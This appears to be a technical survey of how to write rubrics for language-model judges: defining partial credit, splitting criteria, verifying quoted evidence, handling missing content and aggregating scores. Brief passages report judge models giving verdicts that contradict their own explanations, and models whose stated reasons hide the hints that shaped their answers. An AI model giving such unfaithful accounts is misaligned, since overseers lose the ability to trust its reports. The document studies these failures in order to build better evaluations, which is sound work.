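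Contradictions are easy to miss. A judge that stops reading at the first supporting passage will find the correct costs and return "fully satisfied" without reaching the summary. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a judge must not pick the best-scoring line of reasoning from a contradictory answer, and would flag such answers for a human examiner. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a judge decide whether quotations from clinical guidelines support a claim. If a quotation contradicts even one point of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", whatever else the quotation supports. A rubric judge could follow a similar rule, with an exception for reports that openly correct an earlier figure.

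The writer needs to know which type of shortfall the judge found, because each type needs a different fix. Sharma and colleagues prompted the judge to list missing elements along with its verdict. This covers missing parts but not errors or contradictions. A separate field naming the type of shortfall would cover all four cases without adding a label to the scale.

### Writing the boundary into the criterion

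The most direct remedy is to write down what each verdict means for each criterion. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) describes such rubrics, with separate sections for full, partial and no credit on each question. A language model drafted the sections, using rubrics published by the OECD as examples, and a second model returned drafts for revision until they met the instructions. For the cost criterion, the three sections might read as follows.

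| Verdict | Boundary for the cost criterion |
|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | The report gives a cost for each treatment, exact or approximate, and correctly states which costs more |
| Partially satisfied | The report gives a correct cost for only one treatment, or correctly states which costs more without giving both costs |
| Not satisfied | The report gives no cost information, names the wrong treatment as cheaper, or contradicts itself about which is cheaper |

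These boundaries are enough to grade the four reports above, but not every report. For example, a report that gives both correct costs in separate chapters and never compares them fits none of the three descriptions. Trying the boundaries on a few real documents is the easiest way to find such gaps.

Small words also affect where a boundary falls. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a rule that "exactly", "at least", "only" and "each" are not interchangeable. A single price might earn full credit if the cost criterion required "cost information", but could not if it required "a cost for each treatment".

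Defining all three verdicts separately for every criterion takes a lot of work. ResearchRubrics would need nearly 7,800 descriptions. Writing them only for the criteria on which graders disagree, and using a general definition for the rest, may be enough.

### Splitting the criterion

Another remedy is to split a compound criterion into yes-or-no checks. The cost criterion becomes three checks: whether the report gives the cost of treatment A, whether it gives the cost of treatment B, and whether it states which costs more. A report with only one price passes one check and fails two, so the writer can see what is missing. Judges also tend to agree more with people on binary verdicts, though Nagl points out that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

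Splitting a criterion into separate checks changes the scoring, so someone has to decide how to weight the checks. If the original criterion had a weight of 3 and each of the three new checks also has a weight of 3, costs count three times as much as before. If each check has a weight of 1, costs count as much as before, but the report with one price earns a third of the credit instead of half.

Separate checks can also penalise one mistake twice. If a report wrongly puts the cost of treatment B at £2,600 and therefore concludes that treatment A is cheaper, it contains one error followed by correct reasoning. It still fails both checks if one requires the correct cost and the other the correct conclusion. German examination law forbids counting an error again in the steps that follow from it, and Nagl recommends judging those steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. That is fair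 in an exam, which tests reasoning, but a hospital committee might prefer the double penalty because the wrong conclusion could lead it to buy the wrong treatment.

Some checks may not apply. If the report shows that regulators have withdrawn treatment B, there may be no reason to compare costs, and it would be unfair to fail the report on all three checks. Nagl argues that even a binary rubric must distinguish between "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed".

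A flat list of checks also loses the relations between facts. Many good answers have to name enough items from a large set, none of them essential, or give steps in the right order. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues found this kind of structure, or a similar one, in 98% of GAMUT's 1,813 questions. They write a structured rubric, then use fixed rules to turn it into checks. For a question with seven acceptable dishes, the rules produce one important check for naming at least two dishes and seven less important checks, one for each dish. For a process, they produce a check for each step and another for the order. This preserves much of the structure but makes the rubric longer.

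A judge may still give a partial verdict after a compound requirement is split into separate checks, since any one part can be vague. GAMUT's checks are narrow enough for a yes or a no, but its judge can also answer "partially meets". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that verdict on 9% to 14% of checks, depending on which of 14 models had written the answers.

Splitting criteria into smaller items does not reliably improve grading either. Nagl reviews studies in which it did not help, and suggests a compromise with one step for each thing the answer should do and a few binary requirements under each step. For the hospital report, the cost comparison could remain one step with three requirements, which would keep them together while showing which ones the report meets.

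### Short examples and long rewrites

A criterion can also include short examples of what would satisfy it. These examples slightly increased agreement with human graders when Sharma and colleagues compared their original criteria with copies from which a language model had deleted only the bracketed examples.

Rewriting the criteria lowered agreement in the test. The model expanded each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with instructions to keep all the original content and add examples, definitions, boundary conditions and any missing information. The table gives macro F1 for the three-tier verdicts. The judge was apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the scores for the original criteria match that model's scores elsewhere in the 2025 paper.

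| Reports written by | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Google | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Expansion did at least as much damage with binary verdicts, so the problem isn't specific to the middle verdict.

The test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of new content, because the model's expansions added both. New content is a plausible cause of the worse results. Suppose a model expands the cost criterion to mention purchase price, nursing time, monitoring and follow-up visits. The judge would then grade a report that gives only the two purchase prices as partially satisfying the criterion, while a person using the original wording would give it full credit. The human graders presumably used the original criteria, so they and the judge would have been applying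 different requirements.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) also found that examples and context can help some judges but not others. They gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, rubrics for five qualities of school essays. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which reflects how often two graders put a pair of essays in the same order. On one set of essays, adding context and three graded examples raised GPT-4o's tau by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five qualities. Llama's tau stayed level on one quality and fell by up to 0.04 on the others. Examples that help one judge should therefore be tested again when the judge changes.

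### When two labels seem equally right

Even a careful boundary leaves some doubtful cases, and a tie-break rule stops the judge from settling them differently each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instruct their judge to choose the lower verdict when it cannot decide between two, such as partial support over full support, or no support over partial support. The prompt limits this rule to true toss-ups so that it does not become a general bias towards low verdicts.

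The study's human check suggests that the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may still be somewhat too strict. Two people separately labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations that it had already graded. One disagreed with the judge on 6 pairs and the other on 8, and in all 14 disagreements the judge had given less credit. The sample is small and the study did not test a judge without the rule, so the rule may not be the cause. But a judge that treated too many cases as toss-ups would produce the same pattern.

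When two grades seem equally justified, choosing the lower one makes sense if unearned credit is the more serious mistake, as it is with medical claims. In feedback on a draft, the same rule could send the writer looking for problems that aren't there. A person should review doubtful cases that affect an important decision, whichever grade the rule gives. If the relevant text is unreadable, the grade should be "cannot assess" rather than the lower of the two.

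### Faults that are partly present

For a criterion that describes a fault, "partially satisfied" means that part of the fault is present. Take the criterion "The report gives costs without naming a source", with a weight of -4. If the report names a source for treatment A's cost but not for treatment B's, the criterion is partially satisfied. Under the scoring of Sharma and colleagues, the report loses 2 points instead of 4.

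The general definitions of the grades don't suit criteria that describe faults. "Fully satisfied" requires elements that are well developed and suitably detailed, which makes little sense for an error. A report that recommends an illegal dose in half a sentence has the fault just as fully as one that does so over a page. Many faults have no sensible middle grade, so a binary verdict is clearer for them. Where a fault does come in degrees, the rubric can describe the mild and serious versions in separate criteria.

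The tie-break rule "choose the lower label" makes the judge strict on ordinary criteria, where a lower label gives the report less credit, but lenient on criteria that describe a fault, where a lower label means a smaller penalty. The prompt should state whether the judge should prefer the lower label or the lower score.

Criteria phrased as prohibitions cause a different confusion. "The report avoids unsourced costs" describes a merit, so a report with no unsourced costs satisfies it. *Not All Criteria Matter* includes an explicit rule in its prompt that a criterion forbidding something is satisfied only when that thing is absent.

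Judges can understand the text and still give the opposite of the correct verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. The test response was nothing but a request for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the response but gave no explanation. Rubric writers can reduce this risk by describing a fault directly and giving it a negative weight.

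### Guidance from experts

The judge needs subject knowledge to apply even a clear boundary. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 research-report tasks, gives the judge written guidance from a specialist in each subject. The specialist lists what an adequate report on the task should contain, as statements the judge can check against the text, and a second specialist reviews the list. For the hospital report, the guidance might include the prices of both treatments and that treatment B is cheaper. The judge also scores 101 rubric items, the same for every task, from 1 to 10.

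The researchers added these components one at a time and compared five judge models with human experts, who gave 90 ratings to 45 reports. The table shows the judges' average correlation with the experts' scores and Krippendorff's alpha among the judges, which measures their agreement after correcting for chance. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
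|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| The 101 rubric items as well | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The detailed items alone did not bring the judges' scores closer to the experts'. Adding the guidance raised the correlation by 0.13, to near the 0.81 between two human experts. When judges and experts compared pairs of reports, agreement rose from 78% to 84%. The study did not test guidance without the detailed items, so it does not show whether those items are needed. Because DEER's guidance is close to a task-specific rubric, the result supports writing the expected content into the criteria. It is less direct evidence about "partially satisfied", because a 10-point scale has no single middle label.

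### Clearer to judges, but not closer to people

Expert time is expensive, so an alternative is to use disagreement between judges to find unclear parts of a rubric and have a model rewrite them. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split each rubric into smaller clauses and found those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these clauses, adding examples where suitable ones existed. It saw no human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of random clauses from the rest of the rubric.

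On a set of news summaries, clarifying disputed rubric clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses produced almost no gain, so the gain depended on choosing disputed ones. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's tau -0.007, 95% confidence interval -0.037 to 0.021).

On two other datasets, of medical conversations and general chat, Han and Kim found no improvement that met the thresholds they had set in advance. On the medical data they had edited only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the items, so a real effect could have been too diluted to detect. None of the three datasets contains long reports graded on a fully, partially or not satisfied scale.

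The likely explanation also applies to a middle verdict. If judges disagree about whether "considerably more expensive" is a full or partial comparison, an editor can make them agree by choosing either answer. Without human grades, the editor cannot determine which answer the people had in mind, so it may make the judges agree on the wrong one.

Rewriting by a model was not always harmful in this study. When Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the original rubrics once, under instructions not to add requirements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Sharma and colleagues had asked for additions and saw a large loss. The two studies used different judges, datasets and measures, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that adding requirements does more damage than changing the wording.

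Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses mean. For the hospital rubric, that could mean asking the committee whether a comparison without figures should get full credit, half credit or none, and writing the answer into the criterion before grading begins.

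## What does a quoted passage prove?

Readers need a way to check a judge's verdict, even when the boundaries between verdicts are clear. If a judge marks a 7,000-word hospital report "partially satisfied" on costs without quoting it, a committee member has to search the whole report to confirm the verdict. A quotation gives them a passage they can start from and gives the report's writer something specific to dispute.

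Nagl separates three questions about a judge's quotation: whether the passage exists in the document, whether it means in context what the judge takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the credit given. Comparing the quotation with the document's text settles only the first question.

Suppose the judge returns "fully satisfied" for the cost comparison and quotes "treatment B is the cheaper option". Those words may come from the sentence "Older reviews state that treatment B is the cheaper option, which is no longer true." Nagl's legal equivalent is a candidate who states a rule only to reject it. The judge may instead quote "A course of treatment A costs £1,200 per patient", which isn't misleading out of context but gives the cost of only one treatment. A program that checks whether the quoted words appear in the document would accept both quotations.

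### Finding the quotation in the document

The program should start with the strictest test and loosen it in steps. Suppose the report contains the sentence "A course of \*\*treatment A\*\* costs £1,200 per patient", where the asterisks are Markdown for bold type.

| Quotation returned by the judge | Result |
|---|---|
| The sentence with its asterisks | Exact match |
| The sentence without its asterisks | Match after normalising |
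| "A course of treatment A … £1,200 per patient" | Match in two pieces |
| "Treatment A costs £1,200" | Partial match, for a person to check |
| "A course of treatment A costs £1,500 per patient" | No match |

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues accept exact matches, normalised matches and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Normalising puts the document and the quotation into the same form, for instance by removing Markdown symbols, extra spaces and differences between straight and curly quotation marks.

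Partial matching can accept quotations that contain serious errors. The last quotation in the table differs from the report by one digit, so about 98% of its characters are correct, and a program that accepts anything above 95% would accept it. Numbers and words such as "not" should therefore match exactly. An ellipsis can also leave out a "not", so a person should be able to see the text it replaces. A very short quotation, such as the single word "costs", will match somewhere in almost any report, so it helps to require the judge to name the passage as well as quote it.

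*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the accuracy of a judge's quotations depends on what counts as a match. The researchers asked AI models for texts that would breach professional codes of ethics, such as those for Russian notaries and auditors. A judge built on Qwen3.6-27B then decided whether each answer broke a particular clause and quoted the offending fragment. For clauses that prohibit something, the judge found 1,343 violations. Only 62.3% of its quotations matched the answer word for word, but 93.7% matched when the researchers ignored formatting and counted partial matches.

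Most of the gap came from 288 quotations that were correct except that the judge had left out Markdown symbols. Another 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85, about 6% of all quotations, did not occur in the answer. Ignoring Markdown symbols would have raised the match rate to about 84%. Raising it further would require accepting the shortened or reordered quotations, some of which may have changed the meaning. Even with those accepted, the judge would have missed the 95% threshold that the researchers had set before the campaign.

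An exact-match rate of 62% would therefore be a poor estimate of how often this judge invents evidence. The 6% figure is a better estimate, although a fragment that appears in the answer may still not show a violation.

When a quotation fails every test, Nagl recommends running the judge again, having it abstain, or passing the case to the examiner. The failure should never lower the writer's mark. A report may compare both prices well even if the judge miscopied one of them, and changing the verdict to "not satisfied" would penalise the writer for the judge's mistake.

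### Genuine quotations that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues show how large the gap can be between quoting a source accurately and fully supporting a claim. They had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and support every claim with a verbatim quotation. A program checked the wording, and a model judge decided whether the quotations fully supported each claim. The researchers then searched the sections each model had read for better quotations. The table gives the share of all claims that passed each check.

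| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied passages almost perfectly, but most of them covered only part of the claim. The further search raised its figure to 85.1%, so the guidelines usually contained the rest.

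These models were quoting sources for their own answers rather than grading a report. A rubric judge could easily fail in the same way, though, especially if the answer format allows only one quotation. A full comparison of costs may need one passage for each price and another for the conclusion, so the evidence field should accept a list.

A second model can check whether a quotation justifies a verdict, but the result depends on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely tracked how faithful the explanations were, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a random faithful explanation above a random unfaithful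 one.

A more specific question worked much better for at least one of the judges. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, that judge separated the explanations for which this was true from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. By analogy, a second judge would probably do better with "Do these passages alone meet the requirement?" than with "Is this justification correct?", although the study did not test rubric verdicts.

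### RULERS: a judge built around checkable evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes quotation checks part of a grading method called RULERS, whose three stages are fixing the rubric, grading with evidence, and adjusting the result to human marks.

In the first stage, a language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under qualities such as organisation or use of evidence. It also writes descriptions of the score levels and rules for what counts as evidence. The program then locks this material, stores a digital fingerprint of it, and uses it for every text in the task.

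Locking the checklist makes the method stable, because the model does not produce the same one each time. When Hong and colleagues repeated the conversion three times with GPT-4o, the items stayed close to the original rubric, but the kinds of evidence they required varied a lot. For a rubric on summaries, the number of items requiring a single quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A person should therefore review the checklist before locking it, since any mistake in it will affect every text.

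In the second stage, the program numbers the sentences and paragraphs, and the judge scores each item 0 for absent, 1 for partially present or 2 for clearly present. These scores correspond to not, partially and fully satisfied. The evidence required depends on the item.

| What the item concerns | Evidence the judge must give |
|---|---|
| A specific claim, example or error | A sentence quoted word for word |
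| The development of an argument | A paragraph, with a supporting sentence |
| A quality of the whole text, such as its flow | A short diagnosis, with representative passages |
| A subjective or implicit quality | Lower confidence, or a request for human review |

The program checks each quotation against the sentence or paragraph the judge cites. It then adds up the decisions under each quality and divides the total by the maximum possible. Five items with decisions of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6 out of 10, or 0.6, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

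Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a school essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a relief programme. The judge gave the essay a 2 for using evidence from the source, citing a sentence about learning what people in other countries need. It gave only a 1 for explaining how that evidence supported the argument, citing the paragraph around that sentence. It also gave a 1 for spelling and grammar, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The misspelling is the evidence for that score, so a program that corrected spelling before matching the quotation would remove it.

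The third stage, calibration, adjusts for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people. It uses 200 texts that people have already marked. A regression model learns to combine the judge's scores into one number, which the program converts to a mark by rank. An essay at the 70th percentile of these numbers receives the mark at the 70th percentile of human marks. The Seagoing Cowboys essay scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 on its four qualities and received a final mark of 4, the same as the human mark.

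Nagl objects that fitting a scoring rule to human marks changes the grading standard, so in an exam the examiner must review and adopt the result. A practical concern is that the regression in the example receives the essay's length along with the judge's scores, so a writer's mark may depend partly on length, which no criterion mentions.

### Did the evidence make RULERS more accurate?

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four judge models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models) on four sets of texts: school essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by learners of English (DREsS) and short texts written from structured data (WebNLG). RULERS had the highest quadratic weighted kappa in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and text set, all except the two Llama models on summaries.

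The 200 human-marked examples gave RULERS an advantage over the four competing methods in this test, so Hong and colleagues calibrated those methods on the same examples. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Texts | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | Checklist (CheckEval), calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
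| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Texts from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

RULERS keeps a large lead on both sets of essays. On summaries and texts generated from data, its lead over the calibrated checklist is about the size of the reported error or smaller. The calibrated competitors passed only their final score to the regression, so if RULERS also passed on essay length, part of its lead on essays may come from length. Nagl notes that human grades for law exams rise with length.

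In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the rubric in one version and reworded it in another, without changing its meaning. With GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human marks stayed fairly stable for RULERS and changed more for methods that put the raw rubric in the prompt. Agreement was also fairly stable for a competing method that adjusts its scores after grading, so the locked checklist may not fully explain RULERS's stability.

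Hong and colleagues tested what the evidence contributed by removing the quotations and their checks but keeping the checklist. The table gives kappa with its standard error, again for GPT-4o-mini.

| Texts | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| Summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| Learners' essays | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
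| Texts from data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

On school essays, the difference is 0.024, smaller than the standard error of 0.041 on the result without evidence, so the experiment does not show that quotations made the judge more accurate there. That standard error is oddly large, about seven times the one for the full method, perhaps because the reduced version graded fewer essays. On summaries and learners' essays, the differences are also about the size of the standard errors or smaller. On texts from data, the difference of about 0.05 is larger than either standard error, but not by enough to rule out chance. All four differences go in the same direction, which is a weak sign of a small benefit.

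The better-supported reason for requiring quotations is that people can check them. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per school essay, compared with 1,400 for a single overall score. The extra tokens may be worthwhile when someone will read the evidence, but they are harder to justify when nobody will.

### Evidence for something that is missing

A judge that finds no costs in the hospital report has no passage to quote, so Nagl asks for a reason instead. A "partially satisfied" verdict usually needs both a quotation showing what is there and a reason naming what is missing. The judge can quote errors, unlike omissions.

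| Verdict on the cost comparison | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | Both prices and the sentence stating which is lower | These passages make the full comparison |
| Partially satisfied | The price of treatment A | The report gives no price for treatment B |
| Not satisfied, content missing | None | The report gives no prices and does not compare costs |
| Not satisfied, content wrong | The sentence naming treatment A as cheaper | The correct prices show that treatment B is cheaper |

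When a document lacks the content a criterion calls for, a prompt that requires a quotation for every verdict forces the judge to give an irrelevant or invented one. The RULERS prompt sets a fixed number of quotations for each quality, two in the essay example, but instructs the judge to lower the confidence score rather than invent support. A simpler solution is to let the judge leave the evidence field empty.

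A model's claim that something is missing from a document deserves extra suspicion because models are poor at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models the original and edited versions of a text and tested whether they could tell what someone had removed. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, models found insertions with F1 scores between 86% and 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. They did considerably better when a placeholder marked each gap.

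Like a placeholder, a specific criterion helps a judge notice missing content, because it specifies what should be there. In one example from the clinical study, a judge that assessed whole notes passed every version, including one with a missing fact. Checking one fact at a time revealed the omission, and a physician who had not seen the result agreed. A rubric that only requires a report to be "complete" doesn't tell the judge which content to look for.

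A program can also test a claim of absence, though only roughly. If the judge finds no cost for treatment B in the report, the program can search for "price", "cost" and "£" and send any matching passages back to the judge or to a person. An empty search does not prove that the content is missing, since the report may use other words.

Incomplete documents need a separate rule. If the judge receives only the first half of the report, a price in that half still counts, but the lack of one doesn't show that the rest has none. Anichkov and colleagues included this rule in their judge prompt and required "unclear" whenever a finding of absence depended on a truncated answer, but the judge did not follow it. Of 9,450 verdicts, 126 concerned truncated answers, and in 123 of those the judge reported that something was absent. A program can usually detect that a text is incomplete, so the program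 should apply the rule instead of the judge.

Outside sources may also not mention a claim, and this calls for a different verdict. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to check claims in AI-written encyclopedia articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. The judge labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. It could choose "refuted" only if a statement in the source contradicted the claim. If the source did not mention the matter, the judge had to choose "insufficient".

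The prompt stated the rule firmly and gave three examples, but the judge sometimes broke it. A program therefore changed a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" whenever its explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human checker then agreed with 81.8% of a sample of "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 93.9% of a sample of "insufficient" ones. These agreement rates are rough, because each sample had only 33 claims and the checker could see the judge's answer.

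When information is missing, a rubric judge's verdict should depend on which document lacks it. If the criterion requires a hospital report to give a price and the report has none, the verdict is "not satisfied". If the criterion requires the price to be correct and the hospital's price list does not include the treatment, the judge cannot check the price, so it should answer "cannot assess" instead of treating the price as an error.

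When a criterion describes a fault, quotation and reason partly switch roles. A judge should quote a digression if it finds one, but has nothing to quote if it finds none. Some faults are omissions. For "The report gives costs without naming a source", the judge can quote the cost but must also explain that the report names no source for it.

### Did the passage lead to the verdict?

A quotation can be genuine and sufficient to support the verdict without having influenced it. The judge may have formed an impression from the report's polished style and then found a passage to match. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on a distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the decision was made. Asking for the quotation before the verdict lets the evidence influence the decision but does not guarantee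 that it will.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for such hidden influences. They had judges compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same but changed the labels. Some labels named the right source, some were swapped, and others were credible-looking badges with no useful information. The labels affected both the judges' choices and their explanations. The researchers also compared explanations in cases where the choice stayed the same, to detect changes that the verdict alone would not show.

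Splitting the task reduced the problem. The judge first wrote notes with cited passages. It could not edit the notes afterwards, and it scored the summaries from them alone. A rubric judge could do the same with two calls, one to collect passages and another that receives only those passages and the criterion. The verdict would then have to depend on the quoted evidence. But the second call cannot recover anything the first one missed, and an irrelevant impression could still affect which passages the first call selects.

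Asking the judge to explain its verdict is less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning that led them to omit an expected item from a list, then asked them why it was missing. As the title indicates, the models tended not to acknowledge the hint.

Changing what the judge sees is a more direct test. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that their judge had marked as violations and replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" in 91.3% of cases. The rate was lower, at 68.7%, when the replacement came from the same code, partly because some of those clauses also applied to the answer. Three repeat runs with the original clause gave identical verdicts. The judge was clearly using the clause, not just reacting to answers that looked improper.

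Another test found an influence on the judge's verdicts that its quotations could not show. The prompt included two background fields describing how the request might tempt a model to break the clause, along with an instruction not to base the verdict on them. Removing the fields shifted a net 6% of 700 verdicts towards "no violation". The judge's explanations also reused more words from the fields than from the clause. When the two versions of the prompt produced different verdicts, human labels matched the version with the fields more often, by 60 to 17, but the human graders had seen the fields too.

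An author's name, an earlier grade or a note calling the report a weak draft could affect a rubric judge in the same way. Even if every quotation were accurate, this information could still affect how thoroughly the judge looked for evidence before deciding there was none. It is safer to leave such information out of the prompt than to include it and tell the judge to ignore it.

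## How do the verdicts become one score?

A rubric with 26 criteria produces 26 verdicts, and anyone comparing many reports will want a single number for each. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues calculate it with this formula:

```
          sum of (weight × verdict value) over all criteria
score  =  -------------------------------------------------
                   sum of the positive weights
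```

Fully, partially and not satisfied have the usual values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Faults have negative weights, so they reduce the numerator, but they aren't counted in the denominator. A report scores 1 if it fully satisfies every merit and has no faults, and can score below 0 if its faults outweigh its merits.

The table applies the formula to a hospital report graded on four criteria. The last column counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", as Sharma and colleagues do.

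| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Three-tier points | Collapsed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares how well the treatments work | +5 | Fully satisfied | 5 | 5 |
| Compares their costs | +3 | Partially satisfied | 1.5 | 0 |
| Explains how patients take each treatment | +2 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Gives side-effect rates without naming a source | -4 | Partially satisfied | -2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | 5 |
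| Score (total divided by 10) | | | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Collapsing raises this report's score, although it sounds stricter. The report loses 1.5 points for its partial cost comparison but regains the 2 points deducted for its partly sourced side-effect rates. Without the fault, collapsing would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.50. This way of collapsing is therefore strict on merits and lenient on faults. A rule that was strict on both would count the partial fault as fully present, and the report would score only 0.10.

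### What is partial satisfaction worth?

Giving partial satisfaction a value of 0.5 assumes that two partially met criteria are worth as much as one fully met criterion of the same weight. A report that partially satisfies every criterion then ties with one that fully satisfies criteria carrying half the total weight and misses the rest. A hospital committee might not see those reports as equal, because the first covers every topic thinly, while the second is reliable on some topics and omits others.

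Changing the credit for a partially satisfied criterion can change which report scores higher. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Report X fully satisfies six and misses four. Report Y fully satisfies four, partially satisfies five and misses one.

| Value of "partially satisfied" | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
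| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.775 |

Report Y scores higher than Report X when the value is above 0.4. The right value depends on how useful an incomplete answer is to the reader, which can't be determined from the reports themselves.

Vietnam's school-leaving exam gives much less credit for partial success. In one part, candidates mark four statements as true or false and earn 0.25 points for getting two right, 0.50 for three and 1.00 for all four. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) graded eight AI models by this rule. On the 2025 History exam, it placed Qwen3.5-27B at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates, whereas proportional credit would have placed it at the 90th. A candidate who guesses gets two statements right on average, which is a reason for giving little partial credit that doesn't apply to rubrics. Still, the example shows that a result can depend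 heavily on how much partial success is worth.

The scale can also score errors lower than omissions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI gpt-oss model to grade AI advice on 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. For most types of criteria, a met requirement scored 1, a partly met one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error -0.5. The judge could give partial credit only where the criterion allowed it. If four equally weighted criteria each received a different one of these verdicts, the total would be 1 out of 4, or 25 on a scale of 0 to 100.

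With this deduction, a wrong price scores lower than a missing one, and average scores can change a lot when errors are common. When the models had to determine how far a cancer had spread, 48.2% of the verdicts on their decisions marked an error. Deducting half a criterion for each would lower the average score by roughly 24 points compared with treating errors as omissions. The drop would be smaller where a score had already reached zero.

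### The published ResearchRubrics scores

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues published these overall scores for three research agents, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Three-tier score | Binary score | Net weight of partial verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.677 | 0.615 | 12.4% |
| OpenAI | 0.664 | 0.597 | 13.4% |
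| Perplexity | 0.566 | 0.487 | 15.8% |

A partial verdict on a merit adds half the criterion's weight to the three-tier score and nothing to the binary one. Doubling the gap between the scores therefore gives the share of positive weight that received partial verdicts. Google's gap is 0.062, so its share is 12.4%. Partial verdicts on faults reduce the gap, so if they were common, the agents partially satisfied a larger share of the merits than the table shows. The calculation assumes that both scores come from the same verdicts and that nobody raised negative scores to zero.

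The ranking is the same on both scales, and it would stay the same for any other value of partial satisfaction between 0 and 1. Counting every partial verdict as full credit would give Google 0.739, OpenAI 0.731 and Perplexity 0.645. Google's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.018 to 0.008 because OpenAI's reports had slightly more partial verdicts. The value of a partial verdict therefore matters little for ranking these three agents, although it could still change the order of individual reports.

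### Scores below zero

Rao and Callison-Burch use the same formula in *Autorubric* but clip the result to between 0 and 1. Clipping suits a mark or a percentage, which readers expect to stay within a fixed range. But reports at -0.1 and -0.8 both become 0, even though the second has far more serious faults.

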